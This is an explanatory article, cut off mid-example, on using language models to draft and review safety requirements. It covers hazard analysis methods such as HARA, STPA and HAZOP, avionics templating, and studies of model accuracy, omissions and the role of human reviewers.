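# Language Models as Assistants for Writing Safety Requirements: Benefits, Limits and Human Selection

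## Safety requirements and what a language model can do with them

A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do, or must never do, so that a hazard does not lead to harm. Engineers who build aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and cars write these statements before they settle the design, and later test the finished product against them. Most are sentences in ordinary language built around the verb "shall", so they suit a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes new text in reply to a request.

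Language models are of interest here mainly because of the volume of requirements. A commercial aircraft can have tens or even hundreds of thousands, and people must recheck them for conflicts and broken links whenever the design changes. Mistakes in requirements also affect later stages of development. DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016), in *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, examined eight real cases from avionics, the electronic systems of aircraft, and questioned specialists at Boeing and elsewhere. They identified four root causes, one of which was incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements.

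### From a hazard to a line of software

The thermostat of an infant incubator illustrates how a requirement comes about. Lempia and Miller (2009) work through this example in *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook*, a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A sensor measures the air temperature, the thermostat switches a heater on and off, and a nurse sets the desired temperatures at a control panel.

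The work starts with hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. In this example it identifies one hazard, prolonged exposure of the infant to unsafe heat or cold. Lempia and Miller class this hazard as catastrophic and require its probability to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. The sensor, the panel, the thermostat and the heater could each cause it alone, so each gets a share of that limit, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A thermostat that reliable would be very expensive, and low cost was one of the project's goals.

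They add an independent monitor that sounds an alarm. With the alarm and a nurse on the ward, a failed heater no longer harms the infant unless something else fails too, so the failure rates of the thermostat, heater and monitor need only stay below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The requirements for the sensor and panel stay the same, because the monitor depends on the sensor's readings and the panel's settings.

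The safety goal is that the nurse should get a warning if the infant becomes too hot or too cold. The safety requirement makes this goal testable by requiring the monitor to activate the alarm within 5 seconds when the temperature leaves the alarm range, when the sensor reading or the range is invalid, or when the monitor detects a fault in itself. The limit is 5 seconds because the infant should be out of the incubator within 15 seconds and the nurse needs 10 of them. A system requirement then defines the exact condition for switching the alarm on. The software specification gives the format of the temperature reading (a 16-bit number, the temperature in °F times 256) and the memory address where the program finds it. The hardware must provide a sensor accuracy of ±0.1 °F.

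Lempia and Miller attach a short rationale to most of these statements, which often names the parent statement. Engineers call such recorded links traceability. The links run from each requirement back to its source and forward to its design, code and tests. If a hospital found that its nurses need 12 seconds, an engineer could follow the links and see that the alarm now has 3 seconds.

### A poor and a good version

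A purchase description for infant incubators, *A-A-53023A*, has a list of conditions on which the incubator "shall alarm". One entry is "High temperature", with no number beside it. Written out as a sentence, the poor version is:

*The incubator shall alarm upon high temperature.*

A better version, put together from Lempia and Miller's specification, is:

*If the monitor is in normal mode and the air temperature exceeds the Upper Alarm Temperature, the monitor shall turn on the alarm within 5 seconds.*

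The Upper Alarm Temperature has its own definition, a whole number from 99 to 103 °F that the nurse sets.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements work, has nine quality criteria for a single requirement. *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) summarises each in a sentence. The criteria apply to the alarm as follows.

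| Criterion | What it means | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Dropping it would leave a gap | Passes | Passes |
| Appropriate | Right level of detail, no design decisions | Passes | Passes |
| Singular | One thing only | Passes | Passes |
| Unambiguous | One possible reading | Fails: how high, and is it air or skin? | Passes |
| Complete | Holds all the information a reader needs | Fails: no time limit, no mode | Passes, given the definition |
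| Verifiable | Someone can prove that the product meets it | Fails: no pass mark | Passes: heat the sensor, start a clock |
| Feasible | Achievable at acceptable risk | Nobody can tell | An engineer can judge 5 seconds |
| Correct | Represents the real need | Nobody can tell | Matches the nurse's 10 seconds |
| Conforming | Follows an approved template | Depends on the template | Condition, subject, action, limit |

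INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering, has the same nine criteria and adds six for a whole set of requirements, such as completeness and consistency. It breaks these down into 42 writing rules. Several apply directly to the alarm example, including the rules to name the responsible part as the subject of an active verb, avoid vague adjectives, state conditions explicitly and give a measurable target. Others ban escape clauses such as "if necessary" and discourage joining words such as "and" and "or". Under that last rule, even Lempia and Miller's original sentence could be split, since it covers both too hot and too cold.

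A program or a person who knows nothing about incubators can apply most of these rules. Correctness is the exception, because checking it requires the source of the requirement and some knowledge of the ward.

### Wrong items and omissions

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the product meets the requirement, from validation, which checks whether the requirement is the right one. INCOSE phrases the two questions as "Did we build it right?" and "Are we building the right thing?" Timing the alarm with a stopwatch is verification, but it can't show whether 5 seconds is soon enough, which is a question for validation.

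Lempia and Miller's example contains what looks like a slip that illustrates the difference. One requirement for the monitor sets its alarm range equal to the *desired* temperature range, the narrow comfort band, when the wider alarm range must be meant. The sentence closely matches one in the heater control specification, so somebody probably copied it and missed a name that needed changing. The requirement is clear, singular and testable. A product built exactly to it would pass verification, but its alarm would go off each time the air drifted slightly out of the comfort band. This happens in normal running, because the heater only comes on once the air is too cool.

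A wrong item is a requirement that is present but false, irrelevant or unsupported by the project's documents. An omission is a requirement or hazard that should be there and is not. Lempia and Miller give a deliberately incomplete example for a heater. In normal mode, the heater turns on below the lower desired temperature and off above the upper one. Both requirements are correct, so a reader who checks them one at a time will find no fault. But they don't cover the temperatures in between, the start-up mode, or the mode after a failure. Three more requirements cover these cases.

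A missing requirement is harder to notice than a wrong one because a reviewer can check a wrong one against its source but has to learn of a missing one from somewhere else. Lempia and Miller use a table in which each mode has a row stating when the heater is on, off or left unchanged, which makes it easier to confirm that every case is covered. The table helps only with conditions somebody thought of. Another specification can also help reveal omissions. For example, the purchase description lists power failure as an alarm condition, which the incubator's safety requirement omits, although a footnote mentions a possible monitor on the power supply. Lempia and Miller did not intend their incubator example to be a complete specification of a real product. A full review therefore means checking every requirement against its sources and also searching for missing ones.

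Researchers commonly grade a model by precision, the share of its proposals that are right, and recall, the share of the needed requirements that it found. They combine precision P and recall R into a single score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose a system needs 100 requirements. One model proposes 80, all correct, so its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.8. Another proposes 125, including all 100 that are needed, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1.0. Both have an F1 of 0.89. An engineer has to reject 25 proposals from the longer list, but the shorter list omits 20 needed requirements without any sign that they are missing, which is much worse in safety work.

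### The jobs people give a model

*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) surveys recent research by task, without claiming to be exhaustive. Five tasks cover most of what safety engineers might want from a language model.

A model can extract requirements that already exist in a contract, law or manual, or draft new ones, such as safety goals from a catalogue of malfunctions. It can also reword clumsy sentences, classify requirements by type or responsible team, and check a set for ambiguity, conflict or gaps. Breaux and Singhal point to a difference between extracting and drafting that matters for review. Extracted text stays close enough to its source for a reviewer to compare the two directly, while drafted text adds material that may include assumptions nobody stated.

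Current models reword requirements about equally well. *ImReq* (2026) presents a tool that assesses and improves requirements. Its developers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash improve the same 50 requirements from five projects. Three of the developers, who didn't know which model had written which version, preferred GPT-5.4 in 76 of 150 judgments and Gemini in 74. But rewording isn't always harmless. Making "high temperature" measurable in the poorly written alarm sentence requires a number, and if the project's documents contain none, the model has to make one up.

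Researchers call this fabricated content hallucination. Breaux and Singhal expect it most where training text is scarce, particularly for tacit knowledge, the things people know from their work and never write down. One example is how long a nurse takes to lift an infant out of an incubator. They also cite evidence that people trust text more when it is easier to read, whether or not it is true.

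Engineers can partly control a model's output through the prompt, the text of the request. In few-shot prompting, they include a few worked examples, such as three hazards with their finished requirements, so that the output takes the same form. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from chosen documents, such as the project's hazard analysis, and adds them to the prompt. RAG gives the reviewer a source to check the output against and lowers the risk of fabrication, but does not eliminate it. Models may also overlook passages in the middle of a long input.

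### Who goes first

A candidate requirement is one that a model has proposed and no responsible engineer has yet accepted. Human selection is the step in which an engineer accepts, rejects, rewrites or chooses among candidates. Breaux and Singhal distinguish AI-assisted work, where the model helps a person complete a task, from AI-driven work, where the model completes the task alone. In assisted work, the order of events matters a lot.

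The simplest method is for the engineer to accept or reject the model's candidate requirements one by one. This helps catch wrong requirements but doesn't prompt the engineer to look for missing ones. Correcting a whole draft gives a better view of the full set, though the draft's structure may influence what the engineer looks for. The engineer can also do the analysis first and then ask the model to find gaps. This saves less time, but the model's omissions can't affect the list the engineer has already made.

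Lubos and colleagues found some early evidence that it matters whether people judge requirements before or after seeing a model's verdict. They had Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, judge requirements for a stopwatch app and a smart-home system against the nine criteria. People with a software background judged the same requirements before and after seeing the model's verdict and explanation. Agreement between people and model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.40 to 0.75 for the stopwatch and from 0.05 to 0.22 for the smart home. The model may have pointed out flaws that people had missed, or it may simply have persuaded them, and the figures are consistent with both explanations. The second would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion or to overlook what it leaves out.

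### Practice in 2026

The research has grown quickly and unevenly. *Generative AI for Requirements Engineering* (Cheng, Husen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 105 articles from 2019 to 2024, of which 67.3% used OpenAI's GPT models. Just over half of the articles raised the problem of reproducibility. The same request can give different output on different days, which is awkward for a safety record that must still be defensible years later.

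The other obstacles of that period were more basic. Public collections of requirements came almost entirely from software projects, few had expert labels to test a model against, and many industry standards were behind paywalls. Researchers also tended to start with what a model could do and then look for a use, instead of starting with engineers' questions. Newer models have eased some of these problems because they need less special training and accept far longer documents, but public requirements for pumps, reactors and flight controls are still scarce.

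Everyday practice is often informal, at least outside the safety industries. Of the ten practitioners who tried *ImReq*, most of them from small and medium-sized firms in Thailand, none used a checklist, standard or tool to review requirements, and five spent more than five hours per project on reviews. In regulated industries, by contrast, engineers must normally check a tool's output, unless they can show through tool qualification that the tool can be trusted without a full check.

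Software developers have begun to give written specifications directly to coding agents, programs that use language models to write and test code with little supervision. A human programmer who read "high temperature" in a specification might ask how high. Breaux and Singhal note that the field still has no widely accepted benchmark in which an agent must gather real requirements, plan from them, keep the trace links intact and test the result.

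## Cars and process plants: deriving requirements from hazards

Unlike the infant incubator, which stays in one ward and has one hazard, a car can go almost anywhere. A fault that is harmless in a car park can kill on a motorway, so car makers analyse each fault together with the situation in which it occurs. There are many combinations, and changing the function can mean analysing them again. This repetition is much of the reason car makers began trying language models for this work.

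### From a malfunction to a requirement

For cars, the standard ISO 26262 deals with harm from faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 deals with harm from systems that have no fault but are not good enough for the conditions, such as a camera that loses sight of traffic in heavy rain. Both standards rely on hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

Engineers start from an item definition, a short document on what the function does and how it interacts with the driver and the surroundings. They list the ways the function can go wrong, often with the guide words "omission" (it does not act when it should) and "commission" (it acts when it should not). Then they combine each malfunction with driving scenarios to get hazardous events. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,000 such events from industrial projects, includes one in which a car slowing down from 40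 km/h at an urban junction suddenly produces unrequested drive force while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing the lane 33 metres ahead.

The team rates each event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E0 to E4 according to how common the situation is, and controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm. A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest), or into QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. If no rating is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, with 10 giving D, 9 C, 8 B, 7 A, and anything lower QM.

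The engineers rated the junction event S3, E4 and C1, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. A language model rated the same event S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. The ratings differ only in controllability. At a steady 40 km/h a car covers 33 metres in about three seconds, and the engineers judged that a driver who is already braking can usually cope in that time.

Every event with an ASIL then needs a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle that prescribes no technical solution. Here it might be "The vehicle shall not produce drive force that the driver has not requested." When engineers merge similar goals, the merged goal keeps the highest ASIL. They also estimate the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between the fault and the possible harm if nothing intervenes. Functional safety requirements specify what the vehicle must do to meet the goal, such as detecting a mismatch between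 requested and delivered torque and cutting the drive within that interval. Engineers divide these requirements among sensors, software and motors, using techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the component faults that could cause it.

### Control actions and guide words

HARA starts from a malfunction, but System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also covers accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps of STPA, with the wheel brakes of an aircraft as its main example.

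The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as loss of life, and the hazards that lead there, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and which feedback comes back. Then they go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe, which can happen in four ways:

1. The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed.
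2. The controller gives the command when it creates a hazard.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or goes on too long.

Each problem found this way is an unsafe control action, for example "the autobrake controller stops the brake command too early during landing". The analysts turn it into a constraint on the controller, which is a safety requirement. In this example, the controller must keep braking until the aircraft has slowed enough. In the last step, the analysts look for reasons why the controller might act unsafely, such as a false speed reading. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

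Process plants mostly use the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The UK Ministry of Defence's guide to the method describes a team from several disciplines that works from a full description of a process and checks every part for possible deviations from the design intent. The team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling line, the team asks what could stop the water, what would follow, and which safeguards exist. A gap in the safeguards leads to a new requirement, perhaps for an alarm or a second pump. The chemical industry took up HAZOP widely after the explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people.

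In all three methods, part of the work is combining each item on one list with each item on another, which an ordinary program can do without missing any combinations. The rest is judging which combinations are real and how bad they are.

### The Gothenburg pipeline

In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) tried to automate an entire HARA. The team came from Volvo Cars, the driving-software company Zenseact and two universities in Gothenburg. They used ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, but they documented the engineers' complaints in unusual detail.

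The first trials compared automatic emergency braking, which public documents cover thoroughly, with collision avoidance by evasive manoeuvre, which steers the car around an obstacle and was much less documented. The team gave ChatGPT no description of either function. The hazards it listed for emergency braking had the right level of detail, but those for the evasive manoeuvre did not. Nouri and colleagues concluded that tests on well-known systems are suspect, because the answers may have been in the model's training text. This concern also applies to several of the later studies.

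Early on, the team also found that ChatGPT could not read technical figures reliably, so they described everything in plain text. Its definitions of terms such as "severity" and "safety goal" were wrong or too general for car engineering, so the team supplied definitions in the prompts.

The pipeline was a Python script that called GPT-4 for one small task after another and passed each answer to the next task. The model generated malfunctions and scenarios from the item definition, and the script combined them methodically. The model then picked a varied sample of the combinations, worded the hazardous events, rated the severity of each with a reason, and wrote a safety goal for every event rated above S0. Nobody intervened until the end, when the script put everything into a table. A run took less than a day, excluding review.

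Nine safety engineers from three companies, each with at least five years' experience, reviewed the result for the evasive manoeuvre without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it. They looked at 20 hazardous events and returned 71 comments. After discarding those outside the scope of the study, Nouri and colleagues sorted the rest by cause:

- **Scenarios.** Some were so specific that they excluded similar cases, for example by naming a pedestrian where "vulnerable road user" would have covered cyclists too. One had a truck approaching from the left, and the reason for its severity rating called the same truck a large stationary object.
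- **Completeness.** One reviewer missed sharp turns, where an unwanted steering command could make the car unstable. Another could not tell whether anyone had searched systematically.
- **Hazardous events.** Several did not follow from the malfunction in the scenario described.
- **Severity.** A rating of S2 had no stated speed behind it, although the car might have been doing 130 km/h.
- **Safety goals.** Many overlapped, and some contained phrases such as "when necessary", the kind of escape clause that INCOSE's rules forbid.

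The goals overlapped because the script requested each one in a separate conversation, where the model had no record of the goals it had already written.

The reviewers also scored the analysis on a ten-point checklist. Scores were among the highest for whether every relevant event had a safety goal, which the Python script had guaranteed. The reviewers disagreed most on whether the analysis had found all relevant events and worded them correctly. One gave the lowest mark for finding them. After learning that a model had done the work, this reviewer said that scenario identification was "more like a craft" and that no systematic method for it exists yet, so the criticism was partly of the discipline itself.

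For the next version, the team moved to a GPT-4 service inside an unnamed car company and added the company's detailed process description to the prompts, which improved the output considerably. The team also added few-shot examples unrelated to the function under analysis and had the model include background, reasons and assumptions with each answer. An extra step checked whether existing safety goals covered an event. The model now proposed up to four goals for each event, one per strategy: prevent the malfunction, keep the car out of the situation, make the event easier to control, or reduce the harm. If the car's pedestrian detection is weak, for example, the second strategy would bar the function from streets with many pedestrians. Engineers would choose one or more of the goals.

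The final assessment used an unpublished function that the company had already analysed by hand. Four members of the team responsible each spent one to two hours giving the tool malfunctions and scenarios of their choice and discussing the results. They found the goals properly structured and good enough for a first version. They also found that some goals were irrelevant or covered an event only partly, and that the tool had wrongly marked some existing requirements as relevant. Nouri and colleagues considered having the model filter its own suggestions but left this to the engineers, because a filter could also remove something important. One participant preferred more options to "less answers with the risk of missing some".

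This was the right choice for safety, but the assessment is thin. It rests on four people's opinions, with no count of the hazards that the company's own analysis found and the tool missed, or the reverse. Nouri and colleagues call the output comparable to human-written requirements. They also contrast one day with months of human effort, but that day excludes the reading and filtering that the engineers described as time-consuming. According to a disclaimer, nobody used the results in production projects.

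### Giving the model documents to consult

The participants in Gothenburg suggested using the company's existing data and requirements. Balu, Geissler and five colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich tested a related idea with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025). They took 58 questions and answers from a published safety study of Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. Each question named a component and a known weakness, such as camera tracking that gets worse in rain, and each reference answer was the safety requirement that experts had written for it.

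They compared three set-ups, all using GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. In the first, the model had no documents. The second used ordinary RAG, in which a program retrieved the passages most similar to the question from a pool containing the Apollo documentation, without the answers, and text from five automotive standards and regulations. The third used agents. Each document had its own small program that could look up facts or use a summary of the document. A top-level program chose the three most relevant documents, collected a short digest from each, discarded any useless digests and passed the rest to the model.

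GPT-3.5 also graded the answers over ten runs, and Balu and colleagues chart the averages. Similarity to the experts' requirement was nearly the same for all three set-ups, so access to the standards made little difference on the measure closest to correctness. The agent-based version did much better on the relevance of the retrieved text and on how closely the answers followed it. Ordinary RAG often retrieved passages that shared only a keyword with the question.

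The rain example casts doubt on these gains. The experts' requirement was that poorer camera tracking must not lead to a wrong estimate of where other vehicles are. The agent-based version instead required the system not to rely on the camera alone and to also use sensors such as radar or lidar. The grader gave this 4.5 out of 5, the answer without documents also 4.5, and the ordinary RAG answer 3. Naming radar and lidar is a design decision, which a requirement at this level should normally leave open, though Balu and colleagues count it as useful detail. The first "retrieved" digest in the agent-based version is also, word for word, the final answer. The program had written the requirement during retrieval, so the measure of how well the answer matched its source compared the model's text with itself. A reviewer would find no clause from a standard in that digest to trace the requirement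 to. Balu and colleagues left human review for later, and without it the study can't show that agent-based RAG gives better requirements.

### Newer models and the risk ratings

The most direct test of current models is *SAFARI*, from September 2026. Wu and colleagues took its 3,000 events from workshops in which certified engineers had done the analysis for real projects. All the events concern one malfunction, unintended drive force, in varying traffic, weather and road conditions. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each received a scenario and three worked examples. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, graded the free text against the engineers' answers, and its grades closely followed those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

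All nine models were good at naming who was at risk, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 with the worked examples alone. They were bad at describing how the event came about in its setting, where the best score was 0.2. Wu and colleagues call the hazard descriptions plausible, and the descriptions probably do read well. In one case the engineers wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and a rear-end collision, and left out the distance, which it had been given.

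The risk ratings were worse. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the ASIL levels so that a rare level counts as much as a common one. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.261, and chose the engineers' level in 41.5% of cases. Crude hand-written rules, such as "S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved", beat 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on severity and 13 on controllability, but did worse than every model on exposure.

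A rating can be too high or too low. The ASIL D at the junction would have cost the car maker money for a stricter process than the event needed. A wrong QM does more damage, because an event rated QM needs no safety goal, so the requirements will be missing one. With worked examples alone, the models gave QM to 14.9% of the events that the engineers had rated A, B or C. When the prompt also told them to write out their reasoning first, as a reviewer might want, the share rose to 41.0%. For events rated ASIL C, the highest level in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

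Raeisdanaei and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that language models suit the question "what can go wrong?", where a bad suggestion is little trouble for a reviewer, but are much less suited to rating such things as controllability. The *SAFARI* results support the second point, but they cover only one malfunction, and the models worked without a company's own rating guidelines, which had helped in Gothenburg.

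The Gothenburg pipeline ran to the end before anyone checked its output, so a scenario that had lost its slope or its truck went straight into the severity rating. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a later tool that stops between steps. The engineer corrects the system description before the model suggests hazards, and removes duplicates and irrelevant hazards before the tool rates the rest. This should stop early errors from spreading. However, the tool still makes a first assessment of severity, exposure and avoidability, the task on which the models in *SAFARI* did worst, and Fraunhofer gives no measurements.

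### Model output beside expert work

Studies of STPA and HAZOP show how much of a model's output experts accept. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used the ChatGPT version of 9 January 2023 for an STPA of a water heater. They asked it 78 questions of the same form, such as whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the water above 90 °C. They then classified every word of the answers as useful, correct but useless, or incorrect. ChatGPT correctly answered no to the valve question, but added that the valve has no effect on the water temperature, which is wrong because cold water flowing in cools the tank.

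The often-quoted figure of 64% useful answers includes every answer that contained at least some useful text, and 59% of the answers contained something incorrect. By word count, about 35% of the text was useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still only a tank with valves and a heat exchanger. Diemert and Weber also noticed that wrong explanations sometimes led them to insights, a benefit not included in their count.

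Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested ChatGPT-4 on STPA in 2024. According to Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions it produced. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024), who wrote the standard STPA handbook with Nancy Leveson, gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked it to analyze a generic satellite. It produced no hazard in the required form of a system, an unsafe condition and a link to a loss. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied ChatGPT to emergency braking and to managing electricity demand. They found it inadequate without human intervention, but thought it might outperform experts if people designed the collaboration carefully.

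The figures looked much better by 2025. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of the aircraft brake system, the hazards and some examples. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. The second figure is too high. The prompt also listed hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these, including a satellite that can't collect scientific data. The study defines scenarios that don't pertain to the system as incorrect, yet the judges passed all 22. Excluding them leaves 27 of 50 scenarios judged correct and useful.

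In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and compared the resulting HAZOP worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% on similarity to the expert one, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so an engineer would have to discard most of them. A worksheet can evidently match an expert's vocabulary and layout while describing events that could not happen. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures for people to follow.

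Two papers from the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, a British conference, examine coverage as well as correctness. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used prompts to guide a model through a HAZOP of a portable water production system, then had system experts judge the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the results. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared hazard analyses, safety goals and functional safety requirements written by models with those written by experienced engineers. Seldon concludes that the models help with documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but do not replace the engineers.

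Most of the figures above measure wrong items only.

| Study | Model and date | Compared with | Wrong items | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | ChatGPT, January 2023 | Judgement of the two researchers | Yes | No: the questions supplied every possible cause |
| Charalampidou and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, 2024 | Expert correction | Yes | Not in the figure of one half |
| Nouri and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024 | Nine reviewers with a checklist | Yes, as opinions | Yes, as opinions |
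| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | Judges familiar with STPA | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Four models, 2026 | One expert worksheet | Yes | Only indirectly, through similarity |
| Wu and colleagues | Nine models, 2026 | Engineers' project records | Yes | Yes, but only within a given scenario |
| Fulford and colleagues | A language model, 2025 | Expert review | Yes | Yes, as coverage |
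| Seldon | Language models, 2025 | Engineers' own analyses | Yes | Yes, as completeness |

A researcher can find omissions only by checking against a list that experts have made, and such a list has gaps too. In a second experiment, Raeisdanaei and colleagues had a model judge which hazards lead to which losses, using 75 pairs from five examples in the STPA handbook. The model found every link in the handbook and added some that were not there. For a radiation therapy machine, half of the model's links counted as false. One of these, missing from the handbook but plainly right, linked the hazard "a nonpatient is unnecessarily exposed to radiation" to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient".

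A made-up case shows how far this can distort the scores. Suppose a plant has 50 real hazards and the experts list 40 of them. A model lists 45 items, of which 30 are on the experts' list, 6 are real hazards that the experts missed, and 9 are wrong. Measured against the experts' list, the model has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.75, but the true values are 0.80 and 0.72. The comparison understates how well the model avoids wrong items and slightly overstates how well it avoids omissions. An engineer can correct the precision by checking each extra item, but this would not give the true recall, because four hazards are on neither list.

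Siddique also urges caution because the right severity depends on where a system is used. An unexpected arm movement by a robot may be minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Siddique adds that experts disagree for good reasons, and that five engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system. The two engineers who checked each *SAFARI* event did agree about 90% of the time, but they were reviewing an existing analysis, which probably produces more agreement than writing one from scratch. Reviewers who start from a machine's list may similarly narrow their own search.

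An expert list is therefore a fair test of whether a model finds what competent engineers already know to look for, and any item the model misses is a real omission. The list can't show that an item found only by the model is wrong, or that the model and the experts together have found everything. Good lists are also scarce. Liang and Sin (2026), at the Technical University of Denmark, generated about 200 rows of a HAZOP in 20 minutes and had little industrial data to check them against. Companies seldom publish their analyses and, fearing liability, rarely share their incident records. A hazard missing from both lists eventually turns up in those records, often years after the design was settled.

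## Avionics: rewriting requirements into a fixed template

A rewritten requirement is easier to check than a list of hazards, because a reviewer can compare it with the original. Avionics firms have a lot of rewriting to do, since standards and customers' documents are in ordinary prose and the firms' own writing rules often require fixed sentence patterns.

### High-level and low-level requirements

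Aviation authorities assess aircraft software against DO-178C. The standard sets objectives and leaves the methods to the developer, as Umer explains in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). The objectives are stricter for software whose failure could do more harm. Flight control software usually falls under Level A, the strictest.

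Software requirements come on two levels. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, a certification specialist describes high-level requirements as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundary with the rest of the system. Engineers refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. A high-level requirement for the incubator monitor is to turn on the alarm within 5 seconds when the air is too hot. A low-level one would give the memory address to read, the stored number to compare with the value there, and the output to switch.

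One set of requirements can serve as both levels if the software is simple enough, but it must then meet the objectives for both. Some applicants put the two levels into one document without labelling each requirement's level, which prompted *CAST 15*, a position paper by certification authorities. Reviewers of such a document can't easily tell what the aircraft needs from what a programmer chose. A model that adds plausible detail while rewriting requirements can cause the same confusion.

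Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, applied the process to software that keeps a drone from hitting other aircraft. A reviewer who had not drafted the software's 16 high-level requirements checked them against a list based on DO-178C. The requirements had to comply with the system requirements and trace back to them, be accurate, consistent and verifiable, suit the target computer, and conform to the project's standards for writing requirements.

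### A sentence with blanks

Restricted sentence patterns help with several of these points. Ordinary language is ambiguous, and the complexity of formal languages adds to the effort of writing. *A Model-driven and Template-based Approach for Requirements Specification* (Darif, Politowski and colleagues, 2023) uses controlled natural language as a middle way, reducing ordinary English to fixed phrases with blanks between them.

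Their group derived seven such templates from part of ARINC 653 (*Requirements Specification Using Templates*). ARINC 653 is a standard for operating systems on aircraft computers that run several applications. It keeps the applications in separate partitions so that they can't interfere with each other (Lukić et al., *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653-Compliant Avionics*, 2025).

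The template that the group uses most has any number of conditions followed by exactly one action. Here is a finished example, in which OS stands for the operating system:

| Part of the template | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Condition: something happens | When the OS calls the RAISE_APPLICATION_ERROR service |
| Condition: a value | If ERROR_CODE is equal to DEADLINE_MISSED |
| Action: set a value | the OS shall set RETURN_CODE to INVALID_PARAM |

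A program uses this service to report its own errors. A missed deadline isn't that kind of error, so a program that tries to report one gets an "invalid parameter" code back. A tester can set up the two conditions and check for the code. The example probably contains a mistake, because normally an application calls the service and the operating system provides it, but the sentence still fits the template.

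### 98 requirements in, 146 out

Filling in the blanks by hand is slow, so Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi (2026), in *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*, tested whether language models could do it. They took 98 requirements from the parts of ARINC 653 on the health monitor, which detects and handles errors, and on communication between processes in the same partition. They had already turned these into 146 templated requirements by hand, and a requirements expert and their industrial partner had checked the result.

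The models were GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest when the study began, and two much smaller and older models that a firm can run on its own computers, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B (first released in 2023). The prompt contained the template and told the model to split any requirement with more than one subject, verb or object in its action, to keep the meaning, and to leave a blank unfilled if it couldn't find the information for it. The variants added worked examples, passages from ARINC 653, or a domain model, which is a structured list of the standard's concepts and how they relate. The study ran each model in 23 set-ups on each of the two datasets, for 138 experiments in total.

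One of the original requirements states that buffers and blackboards "support the communication of messages between multiple source and destination processes". It has two subjects, so a rewrite by the rules would look something like this:

- *The buffer shall support the communication of messages between source and destination processes.*
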